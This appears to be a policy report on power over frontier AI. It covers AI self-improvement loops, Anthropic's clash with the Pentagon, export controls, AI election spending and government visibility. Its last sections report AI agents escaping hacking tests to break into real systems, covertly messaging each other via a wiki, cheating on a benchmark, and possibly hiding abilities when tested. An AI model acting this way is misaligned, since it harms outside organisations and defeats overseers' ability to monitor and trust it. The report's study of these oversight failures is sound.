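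By their estimate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort with no other help, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent. In symbols, the condition is:

(*g*<sub>A</sub> / *g*<sub>R</sub>) × *u* × 6.5 > 1

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub> are the logarithmic growth rates of efficiency and research effort, and *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 measures how strongly efficiency raises the index. Since the two growth rates are about equal, *u* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

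To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The researchers conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

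The 9 per cent is probably too high, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and because human labour is only part of what research needs. Technical workers surveyed by METR, the research organisation where Cunningham works, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points would mean only about 4 per cent a point. But an average over more than a year may hide a recent increase.

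The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it rises tenfold. If the higher estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent figure. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends partly on which estimate is correct. They describe their calculation as very rough.

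Forecasters also disagree. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an excellent record, gave 8 per cent.

#### Would faster research widen the lead?

A shortage of compute could slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and some algorithmic improvements only work well in very large training runs. The shortage would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would also favour the companies with the most chips, because if AI can supply nearly unlimited ideas, the scarce resource is the hardware to test them on.

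The gains may also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at messy work like negotiation or running an organisation. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A company that led only in narrow abilities could still be dangerous, since hacking is partly a coding problem, but it would find it harder to replace a government's officials or dominate the whole economy.

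Even strong feedback from AI self-improvement doesn't have to favour one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when developers share improvements, AI progress across the industry can become self-amplifying even if no single developer's progress is. Improvements spread through published research and through employees who change jobs. If progress became self-amplifying in this way, every leading company would speed up, and the gap between them, measured in months, might stay about the same.

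But a lead of a few months would matter more if the whole industry sped up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points. At twice that pace, it would be 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could then become large differences in power between companies or countries. A government might no longer be able to wait safely for three months while the second-best supplier catches up, even if it could today.

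### Leads that public rankings miss

Public rankings can only compare models that outsiders can test or whose developers have published results. They can therefore put companies in the wrong order when one waits much longer than the others to release a model. OpenAI, for example, waited six months to release GPT-4, more than three times as long as the median model now stays in first place. If every company waited about equally long, the rankings would be out of date but the order would still be right.

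Some restrictions in 2026 also stopped most people from using or testing advanced models that had already been built, so publicly available models were a poor guide to what companies had. The two models that Anthropic withdrew in June, after the US export directive, were its most advanced. It disabled them for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell the foreign users covered by the directive from American ones. According to a law firm's summary that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the US Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners.

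A company may also be able to use a more powerful version of its model than the one it offers the public. When the British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with closed models, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities. The developer of a closed model can do the same, but ordinary customers can't. Two companies could therefore be level in a public ranking even though one had far stronger hacking tools for its own use.

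Such a secret lead may not exist. Companies have strong commercial reasons to release good models, and a rival may be holding back something just as good. But seven weeks is only the usual length of a public lead, and nobody outside the companies knows how long any private lead lasts.

### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a record of when each company first used a model internally, when it released the model, and when a rival first had one as good. If the delay before release stayed short and rivals kept catching up within months, a lasting private lead would be unlikely. If one company's delay grew while its released models still matched everyone else's, that would suggest it was further ahead than it appeared.

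Measuring the feedback loop would require other data. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff helped a lot without more compute, AI systems working as researchers could probably speed up progress with the chips the company already had.

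Outsiders could misread what a speedup in AI progress means. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, and that fast progress can also have other causes, such as more productive research. In its model, self-amplification depends on the strength of the feedback, how well each improvement carries over into the next model, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly new advances become harder. Outsiders lack most of the information about these factors because it is held inside the companies.

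Some evidence on whether a lead can last is already public. If fewer companies could afford to train frontier models, and the remaining ones raised prices without attracting new competitors, that would suggest scale was protecting their lead. A lasting lead would look less likely if open-weight models closed the gap on tests like those used to evaluate Kimi K3 while using much less compute.

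## Who has prevailed when companies and governments clashed?

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic in a quarrel over military contracts and then cut off foreign access to the company's best models. AI companies and their investors, meanwhile, spent heavily on congressional elections. The government could shut a company out of a market within days, but it had much more trouble making a company supply something on terms the company had rejected. Other governments had little influence over these events, even when they lost access to the models.

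### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat those limits as a security risk at the time.

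The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written for. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not forbid what the law allows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

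The Pentagon had a reasonable point about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Its best evidence came from a meeting in December 2025. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. No army wants to do that in the middle of an operation. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a different supplier.

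Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its terms. It can't see what the military asks Claude, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. Its main leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model. Elon Musk was in a stronger position when he refused to extend Starlink to Crimea, because SpaceX runs the satellites.

#### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The threats contradicted each other, because designating Anthropic a risk would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act would imply that it was too important to do without.

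Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, one of which Congress had passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries.

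Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon's own business. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the full $200 million would be little more than one day's sales. Hegseth's ban on dealing with military contractors was far more dangerous, because it could have cost Anthropic many of its largest customers and suppliers. Government lawyers soon retreated from it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could still use Claude for non-military work. Contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

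The military meanwhile kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Michael would probably not have been trying to reach an agreement if he had really feared sabotage.

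#### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route for appeal. In April, judges in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The main rulings came in late summer and had opposite outcomes.

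| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing the company for its criticism | Limits built into Claude could make it unreliable for military work |
| Practical effect | Struck down that designation and the wider ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

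Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing before punishment. By then, government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Officials had feared that Anthropic would disable Claude during a battle, which it had no means of doing. Lin called this fear a core misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if asked, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A government that had better technical advice, or took it, might not have made this mistake.

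Anthropic trains Claude to avoid certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design future versions, before delivery, to refuse work the military considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

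Katsas's concern is more plausible than the fear of a remote off switch, but the Pentagon already has some protection against it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operations. These tests should catch a model that openly refuses military tasks, but are less likely to catch one that deliberately performs them badly. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned to supply either kind of model.

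On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which that court had reversed rulings for the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

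Until the full court acts, the Pentagon's surviving designation stands. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said only that it did not do so for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits that Lin described as the only ones left in dispute.

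#### What each side got

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but it never got Claude without the two limits. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure. The losses didn't prevent the largest public offering in Wall Street's history.

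Anthropic escaped the harshest penalties because a court, itself part of the state, protected it from the president. On its own, the company could not have forced Hegseth to withdraw the wider ban. The case therefore gives little reason to think that companies have become more powerful than governments, though it is good evidence that the rule of law can protect a company from an angry one.

The Pentagon may even have accepted similar limits from a competitor. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its defence contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's insistence on them, or to its public criticism. Amodei, however,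 reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published. He was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, which is a reason to discount his judgement somewhat. Whether the two companies' limits were really similar depends largely on the exact wording of both contracts.

### The export directive of June 2026

In June, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a danger to American security, the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski say the department was reportedly reacting to the models' skill at hacking. A preview version had on its own found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

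Anthropic withdrew the models worldwide because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. This was especially hard because the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. If a bank in New York holds an account, for example, an AI company can't easily tell whether the employee using it is American.

The harm to businesses and governments in allied countries from suddenly losing the models depends on what they were using them for. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without frontier AI. But they warn that AI is starting to find vulnerabilities faster than organisations can repair them. A defender who loses the best tool for a few weeks may be no worse off today, but may be badly exposed once attackers have a similar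 tool.

Access returned after the Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners. By 3 July, Axios was reporting on the revival of Anthropic's models, in an article linked in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic had also given a co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in dealing with the White House, after friction between Amodei and the administration. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked." He didn't specify what that was, but the remark suggests that Anthropic had not forced his department to back down.

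The government won this contest outright, without a new law or a court order. The company complied at once, even though that meant cutting off its own American customers. But officials were divided. The day after Lutnick's praise, Michael publicly contradicted him by repeating that Anthropic was still a designated risk. A company facing divided officials can look for a friendlier department, as Anthropic seems to have done, but it also has to satisfy several departments with different demands.

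The directive may still harm the United States. Segal warns that politicising the government's relations with AI companies could make foreign partners distrust American technology and adopt less of it. A foreign hospital or ministry that has lost a service overnight has a good reason to choose a slightly worse model it can run itself. If many did so, the next export directive would have less effect, because fewer foreigners would depend on the products it covered.

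### Who may use a restricted model

Before Commerce intervened, Anthropic decided for itself who could use its strongest hacking model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a programme that made Claude Mythos Preview available for defensive cybersecurity instead of releasing it to everyone. The restriction was sensible because a model that finds a flaw in a browser would help criminals exploit it as much as it helps software makers fix it, and the fixes take time.

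It also gave a private company a choice that governments would normally want to make. Whoever has such a model first can look for weaknesses in everyone else's software as well as their own. A country that gets access later has to rely on those with earlier access to report the weaknesses they find.

The US government benefited from this arrangement. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. It charged national security customers nothing for its work on securing critical software. News reports cited in the case say that the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model, while the White House budget office prepared rules for other agencies. All of this happened within two months of Trump's order that the government never do business with Anthropic again. Michael, who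 was still defending the blacklisting, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

Mythos therefore gave Anthropic leverage that it had lacked in February, when Hegseth told the company he had many other suppliers. Fewer substitutes existed for a model that could find flaws in every major operating system, and officials found ways to work with a company they had just tried to ban. Anthropic used its leverage gently and gave the government what it wanted.

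Foreign governments had to rely on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI, for example, lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. These are large, rich allies with something to offer in return. The list doesn't show which governments OpenAI has refused, how long others waited, or whether the partners get the same model as American agencies.

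Anthropic was free to choose its users for about two months. After the June directive, foreign users needed approval from both the company and the US government.

### What campaign money bought

Companies can also try to influence the government by helping to elect its members. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Both networks took money from the AI industry, but they had opposing goals. The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First's total is self-reported.

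| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because the super PAC backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. He found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Donating to a likely winner doesn't change who sits in Congress, though it may get the donor a friendly meeting later.

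#### The New York primary

The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost to Micah Lasher in June. Many people took this as a warning to any politician who wanted to regulate AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes his loss to the technology industry's money, but reports that Bores later called the industry's support "kryptonite" for a campaign.

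But Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice as much as Leading the Future spent opposing him. If money had decided the race, he should have won. The attacks may still have lost him votes by making him the subject of a national fight, and Lasher may have been the stronger candidate. The industry's favoured side won, but the result is weak evidence that the industry's money was the reason.

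The victory also damaged Leading the Future. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the network, which would have matched what he had already given that year. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't contribute again. A company that depends on scarce engineers has to consider what they think of its politics, so its employees can restrain it even when regulators and voters don't.

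#### The midterms

In November, the AI industry's riskier election spending mostly failed. Two committees connected with Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. NDTV Profit puts the sum at $4.1 million. She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican candidates for the House, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after getting more than $500,000 each. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

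AI was unpopular with voters. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds said it would do society more harm than good. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation) cites exit polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But people asked directly about one issue tend to say it matters. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes.

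The Democrats would probably have done well in the 2026 midterms even if AI had not been an issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to shape important races. The votes in 43 cities to restrict data centre construction are more direct evidence of that opposition, because they were only about AI infrastructure.

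Even winning candidates didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, evidently disagrees with the donors too, since he wants federal safeguards. Their support may still have gotten them both men's attention.

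#### Where money may still work

Stopping a law in Congress is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded reporters after the election. If all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republicans, and the president could veto it. The industry can therefore lose an election heavily and still keep the current rules, as long as 41 senators agree with it.

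The industry's money also has effects that nobody records, since a legislator who sees a colleague face an $8 million campaign may decide not to propose a bill. But the midterms may now make legislators afraid to oppose AI laws. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who led the work on such laws in California and Colorado, both won House seats with Public First's help.

Personal access to the president seems to have achieved more than campaign advertising. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump's administration for months to allow sales of H200 chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy them. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments.

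Trump returned the favour when Huang resigned during a scandal in November 2026. He and his vice president pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and it did so within 11 days. Both parties in Congress are now demanding tighter chip controls, and the new Democratic majority has promised to investigate. Influence that depends on friendship with one president can end when that president leaves office, or become a liability before then.

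### How the two kinds of state fared

A company's home government won whenever it only needed to stop something. It was less successful when it wanted the company's cooperation, and each use of its power had some downside.

| Contest | What the US government achieved | What it didn't achieve | What its action cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon dispute | Claude's removal from military systems and contractors' military work | Claude on unrestricted terms, or a lasting ban on all dealings with contractors | A model it had been using in a war |
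| Export directive | An immediate halt to foreign access | Any way of cutting off foreigners alone | Service for American users, and some trust among allies |
| Access to Mythos | Early briefings and use by its own agencies | Sole control over who got the model, until June | Credibility, since it was blacklisting the supplier |

Dropping Claude was hardest where the government already depended on it. Trump's order allowed six months for its removal because the Pentagon couldn't do it overnight. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because other suppliers were willing to replace it, and frontier models were similar enough to make the switch tolerable. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the work, he would have had to accept Anthropic's limits or try to compel the company, which he threatened to do but never tried.

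Dependent states had no such choice. None was a party to either American lawsuit, none could veto the June directive, and their users' contracts offered no protection. They lacked the means to start a clash with a company, so they were not defeated in one. Their experience supports the view that power over AI is concentrating, but much of that power went to the US government. A German or Japanese government that wanted access to the models restored in June had to persuade American officials as much as Anthropic.

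In the midterm elections, companies and investors tried to shape the government from inside the political system, which fits neither pattern. They funded both sides of the argument, and voters largely ignored the richest donors. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Even a donor who can afford almost any campaign can't count on the result, though Musk's money did help Trump's campaign in 2024.

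### Why a few cases can't settle the question

Every direct clash between a company and the government involved Anthropic and the same administration. Another company might have given in sooner. In February Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which could mean that they agreed with him or preferred not to argue. Another president might not have blacklisted an American company over contract terms.

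Public disputes are also an unrepresentative sample, because a dispute becomes public only when neither side gives way early. If an agency drops an inspection after a call from a company's lawyers, or a company quietly changes a product to please an official, there is no lawsuit to study. Either side could be winning most of these private disputes, and the public record would look the same.

More capable AI could change the result in either direction. A company whose model had no close substitute could demand more from a government that depended on it. If the company also had far better hacking tools than the state, the government's threat to cut off its electricity might be less convincing. But officials who believed a company was close to that position would have a much stronger reason to take control of it. The June directive suggests that they can act quickly when alarmed.

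The companies also stayed within the law throughout these contests. Anthropic obeyed the export directive, challenged the blacklisting in court and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, while the industry's donors paid for advertisements. The companies acted as if they expected courts and officials to make the final decisions. No contest so far has tested how a state would fare against a company that no longer expected this and had the means to resist.

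## How much can governments see and understand?

A state can use its powers against a company only if officials know there is something to act on. The common claim that governments can't understand AI combines three questions: which AI systems exist and how people use them, what those systems can do, and why they behave as they do. Companies know far more than governments about which systems exist, and somewhat more about what they can do. They have less of an advantage in explaining the systems' behavior, because nobody can yet explain much of it.

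### Which systems exist and how people use them

A frontier AI company knows which models it has trained and which of its staff use them, and its computers record what the models do. A government can see the models on sale. It usually learns about models that aren't on sale only if the company tells it, an employee talks, a journalist asks questions or an outsider notices something wrong. Even Stix and colleagues, in a report on internal deployment, acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies do it.

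Several accidents in 2026 make it possible to measure how slowly news of AI accidents gets out. They involved AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. In June, an internal OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, other OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Models from Anthropic and Google each entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection.

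The Medicare dates below are in Australian time. They come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the date of the public announcement, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The other dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* and Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). The ranges cover every possible day in April or May because these reports give only the month.

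| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Three companies (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | from 11 July | earliest in April | May |
| Company found out | by 12 August | 20 July | by 24 July | end of July |
| Company told those affected | 10 September | by 21 July | 27 July | date not given |
| Public found out | 24 September | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | 30 July | 18 September |
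| Time before the company knew | up to 54 days | 9 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest case | 9 to 13 weeks |
| Time the company knew before telling those affected | at least 29 days | 1 day at most | 3 to 4 days | unknown |
| Time from break-in to public knowledge | 97 days | 5 days (OpenAI's role: 10 days) | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest case | 16 to 20 weeks |

In all four columns, more of the delay came from the company not knowing about the incidents than from not disclosing them. Anthropic, the clearest example, says OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted it to review its tests. It began on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for months, but nobody had looked for it. A law requiring companies to report incidents would not have helped until Anthropic found the cases, because it did not know it had anything to report.

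Some people in a company may also know things that their colleagues don't. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. But the managers who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not know how significant this was. If an official had asked these managers that week whether the agents were under control, they could have answered honestly and been wrong. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

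#### What the Australian government missed

The Medicare case shows that governments can also be slow to learn what a company has told them. OpenAI sent its warning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity service, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

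(TechRadar and others say that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government. That figure combines the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. In either time zone, the delay was 83 days.)

The government had not noticed the break-in itself either. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the risks of AI agents, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. The directorate did not know that an agent from the same company, OpenAI, had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and that it should have told those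 affected much sooner.

Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the intrusion and announced it within five days, but it did not know that the attacker was an AI system or which company ran it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days after the announcement. Chesterman argues that transparency rules should at least make it possible to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Otherwise, a government could discover an attack promptly and still not know whom to contact.

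#### Incidents that companies kept quiet

Google took the longest to tell the public, about seven weeks. Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, told Google at the end of July, and Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google did tell the three companies, and that a spokesperson said it had notified authorities. Some officials may therefore have known well before the public.

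Google argued that the break-ins had caused no harm and compared them to a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its security. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone to look for flaws. Google's better argument is that its model stopped each time it identified the systems as real. But Google was judging whether an incident caused by its own model was serious enough to disclose.

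Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI also stayed silent for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki site and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledged the incident after a Reuters story and said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

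The table probably understates the problem because it includes only incidents that somebody found. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of records, going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, identified some attempted break-ins that OpenAI had not disclosed, including one in May at a digital library of the University of New Mexico, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

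Most of the information in these cases eventually came from the companies themselves, and OpenAI published a long and unflattering account, so the cases don't show that companies can hide whatever they like. But a government that learns of an accident from the company three months later would be in a much worse position if the company had acted deliberately and wanted to keep its actions secret.

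### What the systems can do

Governments learn what AI models can do from what companies publish, from confidential briefings and from tests. The best-known measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. They score each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

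In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored in the middle. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their use of compute, and what happened after people started using their models.

The averages of 58 and 40 measure different things because the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive. Companies also get credit in the index for publishing information, whether or not it is enough to judge a model's dangers. And because the index covers each company's main public model, a company could score well while using a much more capable model internally.

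#### What a test can and can't show

Testing gives a government evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own description. But tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model with a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at a dangerous task would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.05. Somebody who could run that model 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. Better instructions or tools might also raise the success rate, and testers can't try every combination.

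Tests also stop being informative as models improve. In the British and American comparison with Kimi K3, the leading closed models already completed the simulated network attack in most attempts. Once the best models complete it every time, officials will no longer be able to use the test to tell whether next year's model is slightly or vastly better at hacking.

Testers can make the tests harder, but then they may not be able to tell whether a model failed because it lacks the skill or because the task is impossible. ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face, contains 898 tasks. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22 per cent), and some of those may have no known solution.

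Those 198 tasks also seem to have encouraged the agents to cheat. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board that the agents had secretly set up. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer. Tests hard enough to measure the strongest models may therefore also be the most likely to make them break out.

#### Models that know they are in a test

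The agents also reasoned about how the test would score them. Some found the research paper and code for ExploitGym online, and many obtained the correct answers by cheating. They concluded that correct answers weren't enough, because the published scoring system also checked whether a model had found the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to meet that requirement, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. OpenAI calls such reasoning about training or scoring "metagaming".

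Officials want to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. But a model that can recognise a test might avoid forbidden behaviour or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, much as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. A good result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test.

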